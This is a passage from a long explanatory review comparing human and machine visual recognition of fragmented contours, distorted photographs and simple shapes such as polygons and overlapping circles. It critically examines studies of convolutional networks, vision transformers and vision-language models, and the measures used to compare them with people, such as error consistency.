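With fitted decoders, accuracy correlated at 0.81 with training set size, which therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the variation between models (0.81 squared is 0.66). Computation per image correlated at 0.33 with accuracy and accounts for only 11%. The best model, a recent kind of convolutional network called ConvNeXt, averaged 55% over all conditions. People averaged 59%, and the best person reached 73%.

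Architecture mattered much less. Among models trained on the standard ImageNet set, convolutional networks averaged 32.5% and vision transformers 31.2%, not a reliable difference. The convolutional networks had a somewhat larger integration bias, 10.1 points against 7.8. The researchers dismiss this difference because its p-value of 0.016 is above their threshold of 0.01, though it is below the more common 0.05.

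Neuroscientists have traditionally explained contour integration by horizontal connections in the first visual area of the brain, and Linsley and colleagues built similar connections into their network for Pathfinder. Most models in the larger experiment had no such connections, yet many did better with segments. The 30 versions of CORnet-S, a recurrent network modelled on the brain, averaged 29%, among the lowest of any model family. They had also learned from fewer images than the average vision transformer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of recurrence.

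The comparison found that architecture had a small effect, but it included only designs that can combine information from distant parts of an image. Doshi and colleagues found that AlexNet detected contours poorly when its units covered only small areas, and that an untrained AlexNet never exceeded 60% on the same task, where chance is 50%. A suitable architecture therefore seems necessary, but it helps little without training.

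### What training on fragments changed

The correlation with training-set size can't show that more data caused the improvement, so the team also trained several ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet photographs and fragmented copies of them. Some networks were given copies made of dots, some were given copies made of segments, and some were given both. All the copies had the full number of fragments, so the sparser test pictures were new to the networks.

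The networks trained on fragments became better at recognising fragmented objects and acquired an integration bias, but they became slightly worse at recognising colour photographs. Training with complete contour drawings had almost no effect on integration bias, so removing colour and texture from the training pictures was not enough to produce it. The networks trained on contours are a better baseline than the network trained only on photographs, because the team trained them with the same procedure as the networks trained on fragments and used a different procedure for the photograph network.

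Training on fragments also raised the networks' shape bias, their tendency to classify cue-conflict images by shape, above that of a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images. That ResNet-50's integration bias was barely half the human one. Lonnqvist and colleagues conclude that contour integration leads to shape bias, but training on dots alone was enough to raise shape bias, so the networks did not need practice with directional fragments. The results with visual anagrams showed that a higher shape bias doesn't establish that a network uses the arrangement of an object's parts.

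This experiment is the most direct evidence that training can improve the recognition of fragments without any change in architecture. However, the networks were trained on fragments made by the same program as the test pictures, so the experiment does not show whether training on ordinary photographs has the same effect. The evidence for that still comes mainly from the correlation.

### Do ordinary photographs teach the skill?

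In a summary for general readers, Lonnqvist and colleagues write that the ability "can emerge in AI purely through massive data exposure". A correlation of 0.81 makes this plausible, but there are other reasons to expect a high correlation.

The comparison includes networks trained on a few hundred images, which presumably recognise very little of anything. They would do badly on fragmented objects even if joining contours were no harder for them than any other visual task. Researchers could allow for this by comparing models that are equally accurate on complete contours. If models with more training data still did better on the fragments, that would be much stronger evidence that data improves contour integration in particular.

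Integration bias has a similar problem, since it also increases with training-set size (a correlation of 0.59) and with overall accuracy on the task. Part of the relationship with accuracy is built into the measure, because a model that guesses on both dots and segments has an integration bias of about zero. Integration bias also correlates with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs (0.67), as one would expect if better models simply do better at most things.

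The models trained on the most data also tend to be larger, and most of the largest training sets pair images with text. The 514 networks that the team trained are better evidence of the effect of data alone, because the researchers could vary the amount of data while using the same architecture and training method. But their largest training set had 13.6 million images, while the article says models begin to approach people only at around 5 billion, a scale at which nobody has run the controlled comparison.

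The team has since drawn a more cautious conclusion. Herzog and colleagues write that every network performed far worse than people on the fragmented images, and that the networks' contour integration was "seemingly independent of their overall object recognition ability". In the earlier article, the team had argued that contour integration underlies recognition, citing its correlation with ImageNet accuracy as support. The poster's abstract does not explain the change, but it raises the possibility that recognising contours and recognising objects are separate processes in both people and networks.

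### Practice and experience in people

The fixed order of the pictures could have inflated the human scores. By the time participants reached the 35% level, they had seen each object at four sparser levels, and any learning from those would make the human curve steeper. Starting with the sparsest pictures was still sensible, because people who had already seen a complete boot might recognise its fragments from memory.

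To check for practice effects, Lonnqvist and colleagues recruited ten new people, who saw only the fullest fragmented pictures, the complete contours and the photographs. Their accuracy on the fragmented pictures did not differ from that of the main group. This makes a large practice effect unlikely, but comparing 10 people with 50 would reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more. The comparison also did not directly test for practice effects at the levels in between.

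Practice during the experiment can't explain the whole gap. At 100%, people were almost 40 points ahead of the models with decoders, and the new participants did about as well as the others.

Young children can already recognise damaged drawings, which is a harder problem for any explanation based on the amount of data. Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024), in *Fast and robust visual recognition young children*, tested 128 children aged three to five on outlines that were complete, distorted or partly erased. Each outline appeared for 100 to 300 milliseconds, with masks before and after it, and the child then chose between two objects. Four- and five-year-olds did better than chance in every condition, even at the shortest exposure. Three-year-olds beat chance on complete outlines at every exposure, but on partly erased ones only at 250 milliseconds.

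The models in that experiment rarely matched the four- and five-year-olds. Recurrent networks generally did better than feedforward ones, and more varied training images helped. The full report, *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children*, adds that models matched the children only after receiving more examples of objects than a child could experience. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) asked a similar question about distorted photographs in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* and describe children as more like small adults than large networks.

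These results do not show that people are born with the ability to integrate contours. A child sees objects move, turn and disappear behind one another, whereas photographers usually choose a clear view. Lonnqvist and colleagues suggest that more human-like training images might help more than larger models. On that view, people could learn contour integration from experience without billions of examples. The human visual system might instead start with a structure that makes the skill easier to learn, and these results can't distinguish between the two possibilities.

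### GPT-4o and newer models

The accuracy of GPT-4o, in a version from May 2024, was close to that of people and far above that of every other zero-shot model. It received the same instructions as the participants, including the 12 possible answers, and kept the last six messages of the session in its history. The other zero-shot models had to answer through their existing ImageNet labels, so GPT-4o's lead may partly reflect its more convenient format. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o's training set, so the model can't be placed on the curve that relates accuracy to data.

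GPT-4o may also have found different pictures difficult than people did, despite its similar accuracy. Lonnqvist and colleagues compared accuracy because measuring shared errors can take hundreds of trials per condition. With silhouettes, Athreya and Malladi found that SigLIP was more accurate than people but shared little of their pattern of errors, while CLIP had roughly human accuracy and a pattern of errors close to theirs. It may be simpler to compare which fragmented drawings are hard. Objects that people found hard to recognize as dots were generally also hard as segments, with a correlation of 0.75 in the analysis by Scialom and colleagues, so researchers could check whether the same objects are hard for GPT-4o.

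No one seems to have published results for newer vision-language models on these 48 objects. The nearest test is part of *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) and uses photographs of animals reduced to sparse black-and-white contours. GLM-5V-Turbo named 88% of the animals, GPT-5.1 85%, GPT-4o 83% and GPT-5.5 73%. Seven people averaged 71%, but each apparently saw only five of these pictures. That makes about 35 answers, too few to show a difference between people and GPT-5.5.

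Several models even did better on the contours than on the original photographs. Pu and colleagues suggest that removing texture made the shape easier to recognise. Another likely reason is that they discarded unrecognisable and badly distorted contour pictures, keeping only 306 of 800, while the photograph test used all 800.

Success on these contours did not carry over to animals drawn as grids of text symbols. People named 69% of those, GPT-4o 47%, GPT-5.5 less than 1% and GLM-5V-Turbo none. A high score on one kind of fragmented picture therefore does not reliably predict a high score on another, even though both tests require a viewer to combine small marks into an animal.

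Models also do badly on older psychological tests of incomplete pictures. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) included three tests of "closure speed", the ability to quickly see an incomplete or obscured picture as a recognisable whole. University students scored between 55% and 77%. GPT-5.5, which had the best overall score in an updated version of the benchmark, scored between 5% and 12.5%, and none of the 39 models exceeded 25% on any of the three tests.

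The experiment used everyday objects, so it does not show how well models would cope with broken geometric figures. The 12 categories have very different shapes, so a few fragments that suggest two circles side by side may be enough to choose "binoculars". The fragments of a heptagon and an octagon are nearly identical, so a viewer has to judge their number or exact arrangement to tell the two shapes apart. The experiment also did not compare removing corners with removing the stretches of outline between them, as Biederman's and Panis's teams did with people.

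## Noise, blur and lost contrast

Noise, blur and low contrast weaken the whole picture at once, so the viewer has no undamaged corner or side to rely on. Erasing part of an outline, by contrast, leaves the remaining pieces sharp. In 2018, networks were much worse than people at recognizing images degraded across the whole picture. The best models are now at least as accurate as people on the same tests, but they still tend to fail on different images than people do.

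### People and three networks in 2018

Geirhos and colleagues ran 12 experiments, each distorting photographs in a different way, and collected 82,880 answers from people. Three to six people took part in each experiment. The three networks, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, were trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

People and networks did about equally well when the pictures had no colour. People did slightly better at low contrast and much better under uniform noise and blur. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* measured how degraded a picture had to be for accuracy to fall to 50%. By this measure, people tolerated visibly more noise than the networks.

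The networks also began to repeat themselves. In strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 called almost every picture a bottle, much as ResNet-18 called badly damaged polygons squares. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with entropy:

entropy = −(sum over the 16 answers of share × log₂ share)

The entropy of a viewer's answers is 4 bits if the viewer gives all 16 answers equally often, and 0 if the viewer always answers "bottle". People used the answers about equally often at every level of damage, while the entropy of all three networks' answers fell as the pictures got worse.

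The researchers tried to even out the networks' answers by picking each one at random according to the probabilities the network had assigned. Accuracy dropped sharply. However, this method only adds randomness, so it doesn't test whether a network would do better without its fixed preference for "bottle".

### Training on the wrong noise

The team then tested whether training on distorted photographs would help, using new copies of ResNet-50. A network trained on one distortion far outperformed people on that distortion, but the improvement rarely carried over to others. Networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise were close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa.

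Training on more kinds of image didn't solve the problem. The team trained two networks on eight kinds of image each, leaving out uniform noise for one and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Both did well on the kinds they were trained on. On the noise left out of their training, they scored 11% to 14%, compared with 6.25% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

A possible explanation is that a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise could learn to ignore black and white pixels and use the rest. This would work because the researchers lowered the contrast of the photographs to 30% before adding noise, so every fully black or white pixel was noise. It would not help with uniform noise, which changes every pixel.

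The two kinds of noise look alike to people, and Geirhos and colleagues expected people to do about equally well on both. But they compared the two kinds only informally and never tested participants on salt-and-pepper noise. The networks' failure is well established, but it is a reasonable assumption that people would do about equally well on both.

### What error consistency adds

Two viewers can be equally accurate and still fail on different pictures. *Beyond accuracy* measures this with error consistency, the kappa score (κ) that Athreya and Malladi used for silhouettes. κ is the viewers' agreement beyond chance, divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance.

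Suppose two viewers are each right on 80 of 100 images. If their errors were unrelated, they would be expected to both be right on 64 images and both be wrong on 4, an agreement of 68%. If they actually agree on 76%, κ is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.25. They are then both wrong on 8 images, twice as many as expected by chance.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) explain this number more intuitively in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. Two equally accurate viewers would have a κ of 0.25 if one copied the other's answers on a quarter of the images and answered independently on the rest.

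The measure needs many trials, since the whole result in the example depends on four extra shared errors. With 100 images, two viewers whose errors were unrelated would often score between about −0.2 and 0.2. With 1,000 images, the range narrows to between about −0.06 and 0.06. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per viewer and an accuracy of around 75%, because a viewer who makes few errors leaves few to compare.

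Error consistency (κ) is also hard to interpret when one of the two being compared is much more accurate than the other. If a person is right on 80% of images and a model on 95%, κ can be at most 0.35, which happens when the person misses every image the model misses. A model that made no errors would score zero. As models become more accurate than people, a low score may therefore reflect the gap in accuracy as well as any difference in how they recognize images.

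Like accuracy, the measure also ignores what the wrong answer was, so two quite different mistakes on the same image count as agreement.

### Fifty-two models in 2021

The people in the 2018 experiments each saw different images, so nobody could calculate error consistency from their answers. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) therefore collected new data for *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They combined 85,120 answers from 90 people, who saw each image for 200 milliseconds, and compared them with those of 52 models. Twelve of the 17 image sets were based on the earlier distortions. The other five included silhouettes and edge drawings, which are the closest to simple shapes.

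On average, people were right on 72% of the images, and their error consistency with one another was 0.43. These are the scores of some of the models:

| Model | Training images | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 56% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50 (SWSL) | 940 million | 68% | 0.211 |
| ResNet-101 (BiT-M) | 14 million | 67% | 0.252 |
| Vision transformer, large | 1 million | 71% | 0.222 |
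| Vision transformer, large | 14 million | 73% | 0.206 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 83% | 0.169 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 71% | 0.281 |

More training data clearly went with higher accuracy, but not consistently with more human-like errors. CLIP had the highest error consistency with humans of all 52 models, but Noisy Student, trained on almost as many images, had lower error consistency than an ordinary ResNet-50. Training a ResNet-50 on 940 million images instead of 1 million raised its accuracy by 12 percentage points but barely changed its error consistency.

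Across all 52 models, those trained on larger datasets had higher error consistency on average, and the difference was statistically reliable. But when Klein and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in these scores, they could not clearly distinguish any model from those ranked next to it, although the gap between people and models remained.

### Silhouettes and edge drawings

On 12 of the 17 sets, including uniform noise and low contrast, the best models were more accurate than people, but more accurate models did not make more human-like errors. People were still more accurate on the other five sets, which were silhouettes, edge drawings, sketches, blurred images and pictures with conflicting shape and texture. On these five, more accurate models did make more human-like errors.

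Part of this split may come from the measure itself, because the highest κ a model can reach rises as its accuracy gets closer to human accuracy. Improving a model therefore raises that limit where people are ahead and lowers it where models are ahead.

The silhouette and edge sets each contained 160 images, and ten people classified each set. *Beyond accuracy*, an earlier analysis of the same silhouettes, reports that people were 75% accurate and 16 convolutional networks averaged 54%. On the edge drawings, those networks' error consistency with people was close to zero, although the networks agreed strongly with one another. In the 2021 study, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 had an error consistency with each other of 0.71 on silhouettes and 0.68 on edge drawings. Evidently, two networks with different designs can fail on largely the same drawings, and these differ from the ones people get wrong.

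### Where models stand now

The strongest recent evidence on these 17 sets comes from Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*. They tested a large version of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP trained on about two billion images. It classified 78% of the images correctly, 6 points more than people did. It was also more accurate than the CLIP model in the 2021 study, but its errors were no more human-like, since both models had an error consistency with people of 0.28.

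Blurring images slightly before showing them to OpenCLIP raised its error consistency to 0.37, the highest score so far for a method not fitted to the benchmark's own images. The previous record was 0.31, set by Imagen, an image generator that researchers had adapted to classify pictures. Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail, and shrinking the pictures in the same way raised OpenCLIP's score to 0.35. The shrinking may therefore at least partly explain Imagen's result, which some had credited to its ability to generate images.

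Wolff and colleagues think blur helps because human vision also loses fine detail when a picture appears for only 200 milliseconds. The amount of blur that worked best roughly matched known measurements of this loss. But the blur also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to 72%, exactly the human average. κ can be higher when the two accuracies match, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the model now recognises objects more as humans do.

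High accuracy on these tests also means less than it did in 2018. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that training sets collected from the web already contain noisy and blurred pictures, so a model may already have been trained on these kinds of distortion. They designed six distortions that hardly ever occur online, such as rebuilding a photograph from small tiles that are themselves pictures. Nineteen people saw each image for 2.5 seconds, far longer than in the older experiments, but the best models still matched or beat the best participants.

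This is good evidence that humans no longer outperform the best models on distorted photographs. It doesn't show whether models still fail to transfer from one kind of noise to another, as they did in 2018. Testing that would require a model that has never seen one of the kinds of noise, which is hard to be sure of for any model trained on billions of web images.

The amount of damage also affects which models' errors seem most human. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the 2021 data, grouping the distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy. Under mild damage, the errors of convolutional networks were more human-like than those of vision transformers. Under severe damage, the order reversed, and the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero for blur and uniform noise. Models trained on images and text, such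 as CLIP, did well at both levels. No model agreed with people as much as people agreed with one another.

Training can also make the decline in accuracy more human-like. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports on networks trained on images in a sequence modelled on the development of human sight. As blur increased, their accuracy roughly followed that of people, and under severe noise or blur it was about twice that of ordinary networks. The sequence starts with blurred images, so the networks had been trained on blur, but that doesn't obviously explain the improvement under noise.

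### Blurred pictures and vision-language models

Vision-language models can give the same answer to a sharp picture and a blurred one while making little use of the picture. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blurred the images in 12 sets of questions in seven steps. Three small models kept 29% to 48% of their original answers through every step, even though the strongest blur made the outlines of objects indistinguishable. Many of these answers must have come from the wording of the question or from general knowledge. A robustness test therefore has to check that the model needs the image to answer.

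*Believing Is Seeing* (2026) found that some models shrink every picture to 224 or 336 pixels across, which removes most of the noise or blur added to a larger version. For example, if a model shrinks a picture from 896 to 224 pixels across by averaging, each new pixel combines 16 old ones, and noise that is independent between pixels falls to a quarter of its strength. The model may then look robust even though little noise reached it. Experimenters can avoid this by adding the noise or blur after shrinking the picture to the model's input size.

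### From photographs to polygons

Almost all of this evidence comes from photographs of objects. No published study seems to compare people and networks on plain polygons under increasing noise or blur. Baker and colleagues used noise and low contrast with Kanizsa squares, but their aim was to find out which pixels mattered to AlexNet. Dickinson and colleagues measured human thresholds with nearly circular figures, but varied the size of the bumps and added no noise.

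Noise, blur and lost contrast would probably affect polygons very differently from photographs. Low contrast should matter least for polygons. A digital greyscale image usually has 256 levels of brightness. At 1% contrast, a photograph keeps only about four of them and loses nearly all its shading. A black polygon on white needs only two levels, so all the information survives, and a program could restore the original by stretching the contrast. If a network failed on the faint polygon, it would therefore be because the network wasn't sensitive enough. People would have a harder time, because the eye can't detect arbitrarily small differences in brightness.

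Blur would degrade thin outlines more than photographs. One of the milder blurs in the 2018 study, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, would leave a line one pixel wide with about 13% of its contrast. A filled polygon would stay black in the middle and blur only at its edges. Results from silhouettes may therefore be a poor guide to line drawings, even when the shapes are identical.

Blur also removes the differences between polygons with many sides. In an octagon with an outline 400 pixels long, the corners are only 5 pixels farther from the centre than the middles of the sides are. In a triangle with an outline of the same length, the difference is 38 pixels. A blur that makes the octagon look roughly like a circle would leave the triangle easy for both people and networks to recognise, and an average score over all polygons would hide this difference between the shapes.

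A viewer can overcome noise by combining information along a line. Suppose the octagon is drawn at 30% contrast with a line one pixel wide, and uniform noise of up to 0.35 in either direction is added on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A single pixel of the line then differs from the background by 1.5 times the standard deviation of the noise, so many background pixels will look just as dark. Averaged over the 50 pixels of one side, the difference is about ten times the standard deviation of the remaining noise. A viewer who pools brightness along straight lines should find the side easily, while one who relies on small patches may miss it. Polygons in noise would therefore test contour integration more directly than noisy photographs do, because photographs also contain large areas of light and dark that remain visible through the noise.

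Two of the findings from photographs should carry over to simple shapes. Networks trained only on clean images should favour one or two answers as the damage grows, since this happened with both noisy photographs and broken polygons. Training a small network on one kind of damage is also unlikely to help it with another, so training on polygons with random gaps may do nothing for its recognition of polygons in noise. The accuracy of the best models is less likely to carry over, because they were trained on many noisy and blurred photographs but probably on few noisy images of shapes such as heptagons.

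An experimenter could test this by finding the amount of noise at which each person's and each network's accuracy on six polygons falls to 58%, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. They would then switch to salt-and-pepper noise, at a strength that keeps people's accuracy at 58%, and see whether the networks' accuracy falls below that.

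## Vision-language models on polygons, circles and hidden figures

A vision-language model's failure to recognise a broken octagon means little unless the model can recognise a whole one. Tang and Ley's networks were almost perfect on whole polygons because they had been fine-tuned on them. Vision-language models usually get no special training on such pictures, and in 2024 and 2025 many of them could not reliably count a few overlapping circles or name an intact octagon. Newer models do far better on some of these tests, but the ones tested so far still miss most words and animals hidden in a scene.

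In most of these models, an image encoder, often a vision transformer, turns the picture into vectors. A projection layer converts the vectors into a form the language model can process, and the language model generates an answer from them and the question. The answer can be wrong because the encoder loses the necessary information or because the language model does not use it. The language model may also base its answer on what such pictures usually show rather than on the picture itself.

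### Circles, lines and grids

In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) introduced BlindTest, a set of seven tasks that use simple drawings and require almost no knowledge of the world. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Task | Average of the four models | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Do two filled circles overlap or touch? | 87% | 50% |
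| Which letter of a word has a red circle round it? | 79% | 6% |
| Count 2 to 5 nested squares | 75% | 25% |
| How often do two bent lines cross (0, 1 or 2)? | 57% | 33% |
| Count the coloured paths between two stations | 49% | 33% |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 47% | 5% |
| Count 5 to 9 overlapping circles | 39% | 20% |
| Count 5 to 9 overlapping pentagons | 31% | 20% |

Circles and pentagons belong to the same task but count separately in the overall average, which was 58%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 78%. The researchers expected people to score 100% but did not test any.

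Crowding caused much of the difficulty. When the team moved the overlapping shapes apart, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 66% to 100% on circles and from 78% to 100% on pentagons. The model could therefore interpret the question and count that many shapes.

When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted a picture with more than five circles, it answered "five" 99.74% of the time. It scored 20.25%, and a model that always answered "five" would score 20%. Moving the circles apart did not fix this. The researchers attribute it to the Olympic logo, which has five rings in a similar arrangement. This is plausible because the models gave "five" as a wrong answer much less often for pentagons.

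To find where the information was lost, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues fitted linear decoders to the image encoders of two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B and Phi-3.5-vision, using the two-circle and crossing-lines tasks. The decoders were right at least 99.4% of the time, both before and after the projection layer. The models themselves scored 73% and 84% on the circles, and 33% and 38% on the lines, where guessing gives 33%. In these two models, the information reached the language part, which often did not turn it into correct answers.

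The researchers expect the same of most vision-language models, since many use similar encoders. But the decoders covered only two small models and two tasks, and judging whether two circles overlap takes less information than counting nine pentagons. The decoders also learned from thousands of examples of each task. Stronger support comes from the LLaVA-OneVision family, whose smallest and largest versions use the same image encoder. The largest version was much better than the smallest at reading circled letters and counting separated shapes, so the language part must have made a difference.

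Decoders trained on circles that barely overlapped or nearly touched also worked perfectly on clearer cases, but decoders trained on the clearer cases did poorly on close ones. Similarly, a language model that learned mainly from clearly separated objects might miss a narrow gap because it never learned to use the encoder's signal for one.

### Counting the sides of whole polygons

*Forgotten Polygons* (Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2025) used the same six shapes as Tang and Ley. Each of its 2,000 pictures showed a filled regular polygon, and the polygons varied in colour, size and angle. Thirteen models had to name the shape and, in a separate question, count its sides. The results below are for four of the models, with naming accuracy first and counting accuracy second.

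| Model | Pentagon | Hexagon | Heptagon | Octagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% / 100% | 68% / 78% | 92% / 58% | 49% / 71% |
| Qwen2-VL | 97% / 99% | 92% / 88% | 14% / 3% | 99% / 97% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 54% / 72% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 99% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0% / 0% | 94% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 26% / 99% |

All four models were at least 97% accurate on triangles and squares. According to the paper's abstract, the top models score below 50% at identifying regular polygons, but that holds only for particular shapes. Averaged over all six shapes, GPT-4o was correct about 84% of the time at both naming and counting.

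Some of the high scores may come from default answers. LLaVA-NeXT correctly named 94% of the hexagons but never counted their sides correctly, while it counted the sides of octagons almost perfectly. A model would get roughly these scores if it called most polygons with five or more sides hexagons and said they all had eight sides.

When the researchers asked in words alone how many sides each shape has, all 13 language models were always right. Rudman and colleagues therefore blame the image encoder, whereas BlindTest's results suggest that the problem is in the language part. Rudman and colleagues' main evidence comes from comparing the encoder's vectors for different pictures. In LLaVA-OneVision, 99.1% of the triangles' 20 nearest neighbours were also triangles, but only 41.1% of the heptagons' were heptagons. Most of the heptagons' other neighbours were hexagons or octagons.

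Nearest neighbours are weaker evidence of what the vector encodes than a fitted decoder is. Suppose one number in the vector gives a polygon's size on a scale from 0 to 100, and a second is 0 for a heptagon and 1 for an octagon. A heptagon's nearest neighbours would be polygons of similar size, and about half of them would be octagons. But a decoder that used only the second number would always tell the two shapes apart.

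LLaVA-OneVision named hexagons and octagons perfectly, although its vectors for the two shapes overlap in the researchers' plot. Its encoder must therefore have kept a difference that the plot doesn't show. It may still have lost the smaller difference between a heptagon and either shape. Fitting a linear decoder to the same vectors would be a simple way to find out.

### Unfamiliar shapes

A model that really counts sides should also manage shapes that have no name. Rudman and colleagues joined pairs of regular polygons along a shared side, which gives

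number of sides = s₁ + s₂ − 2

where s₁ and s₂ are the numbers of sides of the two polygons. A triangle on a square, for example, has five sides. Most models scored 0% on most pairs.

Some of these pairs are poor tests. The corners of a triangle and a hexagon measure 60 and 120 degrees, which add up to 180, so the outline runs straight at both ends of the shared side. The combined figure has five sides, although the formula gives seven. When a triangle is joined to a heptagon, the outline bends by only about 9 degrees at those points, which people could easily miss.

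In a more convincing comparison, GPT-4o gave the correct number of sides for arrows, stars and plus signs 84% to 89% of the time, but never for an arrow on top of a plus sign. The combined figure has 15 sides, only three more than a plus sign, so the extra sides are unlikely to explain the drop. GPT-4o had probably learned how many sides the familiar figures have.

### Labels and prompts

The team then labelled each side of a regular heptagon and told the models to use the labels when counting. These are GPT-4o's results:

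| Labels on the sides | Plain question | Prompt that refers to the labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 41% (ordinary step-by-step prompt) |
| Numbers 1 to 7 | 43% | 100% |
| Letters A to G | 59% | 100% |
| Random numbers | 31% | 100% |
| Random letters | 7% | 93% |

The rise from 7% to 93% highlighted in the abstract is attributed there to an irregular polygon, but in the results table these figures are for the regular heptagon. The 7% is also an unusually low starting point, because random letters without the special prompt lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from the 22% it achieved on the unlabelled figure. With both the letters and the prompt, its accuracy was 93% on the heptagon and 96% on the arrow and plus sign.

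Numbers from 1 to 7 almost reveal the answer, and although random letters do not, a model can still count seven letters without perceiving any sides. The result shows that GPT-4o could count items that were easy to list, but not whether it could see the sides.

An ordinary step-by-step prompt raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy on the unlabelled heptagon from 0% to 99%, but left it at 0% on the arrow and plus sign. The heptagon was the only regular polygon on which the prompts were tested, so the prompt may simply have changed the model's default answer to "seven".

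Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed a cleaner test in *Diagnosing the Reference Gap*. They kept the question the same and changed only whether every shape in the scene had a number. A typical question asked how many triangles there were among other shapes, so the model still had to recognise each one. Numbering the shapes raised accuracy by between 6 and 17.5 percentage points in the five models tested: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen3-VL-30B and InternVL3.5-38B.

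The researchers think models lose track of which shapes they have counted. When the shapes weren't numbered, GPT-5.4 mini usually referred to them vaguely, as in "the upper-left one", and sometimes counted the same one twice. It gained about 17 points when the shapes were numbered. Gemini, which often numbered the shapes itself or went through them row by row, gained only 6.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised 95.9% of single shapes but counted correctly in only 72% of scenes. Small recognition errors could add up to this gap without any failure after recognition. If a scene had eight shapes and any mistake changed the count, a model with 95.9% accuracy on each would count correctly in 0.959⁸ of the scenes, which is also about 72%. The effect of numbering is better evidence of a failure after recognition because the shapes themselves stayed the same.

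The same models also had trouble with small visual differences. When they ranked shapes by size, they put at least 97.5% of clearly different pairs in the right order, but only 67.5% to 82.2% of the most similar pairs.

### How newer models score

BlindTest is now close to solved. Qwen reports that its open model Qwen3.5-27B scores 96.9%, compared with 85.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 75.8% for GPT-5 mini. The side-counting scores are presumably out of date too, because the newest OpenAI model in that study was GPT-4o.

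Some of the progress on BlindTest may be limited to drawings like those in the test, since its images and code are public and developers can train models on similar images. On BabyVision, another test of basic visual skills, Qwen3.5-27B scores only 34.8%, or 44.6% when it can run code. Qwen lists 49.7% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34.4% for GPT-5.2 and 14.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports a comparison with children in which three-year-olds scored about 40%, Gemini 3 Pro about 45% and six-year-olds about 65%.

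### When people need more time

Models tend to fail on the geometric problems that people solve slowly. In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) found this with an odd-one-out task. Each trial showed six drawings, five that followed a geometric rule, such as two lines being parallel, and one that broke it. The study used 37 rules and tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5-VL.

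The more time people spent on a rule, the less accurate the models were on it, with a correlation of −0.73. The researchers think people solve harder problems by attending to one part of the picture after another. Models also reason in steps, but they do so in text, without looking at the image again.

Ordinary difficulty could produce the same correlation. The models also did worse on rules where people made more mistakes, with a correlation of 0.75. Response time would be more informative if it still predicted the models' errors among rules that people get right equally often.

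The same study included a counting experiment with pictures of one to eight shapes, either apart or heavily overlapping, and either all the same colour or each a different colour. Overlap sharply lowered the models' accuracy, while people mostly took longer and made only slightly more errors. The models did much better on overlapping shapes when the colours differed. Different colours make the edges easier to separate, but they also give the model a way to refer to each shape, as the numbers did in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

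### Global structure without local clues

In all these tasks a model might use a local clue, such as the angle at one corner. Zhou, Zheng and Zhao (2025) tried to rule this out in *TopoPerception* by asking about topological properties, such as the number of holes or whether two regions connect. These properties stay the same when a figure is stretched or bent, and they can't be determined from any small patch of the image.

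The pictures were maze-like patterns of three topological types. The question and its five possible answers never changed, and two of the answers were always wrong. Guessing among all five would therefore score 20%, while always choosing the same one of the three valid answers would score 33.3%. On the easiest level, with 300 images, the scores were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% |
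| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| o3 | 12.0% |

The models scored low. More tellingly, each model chose the answers in nearly the same proportions for all three types of picture, so its answers apparently did not depend on what the picture showed.

Zhou and colleagues also conclude that models with stronger reasoning perceive global structure less well, because the stronger model in each family scored lower. Their own finding about the answers suggests a simpler explanation. If a model's choices don't depend on the picture, then

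accuracy = share of valid answers / 3

o3's accuracy of 12% means that it chose a valid answer only about 36% of the time, while GPT-4o's 22% corresponds to 66%. The difference reflects how often each model picked an answer that could never be right, and is not evidence that one perceived the patterns better.

The study did not test people. The easiest patterns also measure only 29 by 29 pixels, so an encoder with 16-pixel patches would divide each one into about four pieces unless they were enlarged first. But higher resolution alone may not solve the problem, because newer models also failed to count the closed loops in realistic pictures of tangled ropes.

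### Hidden words and animals

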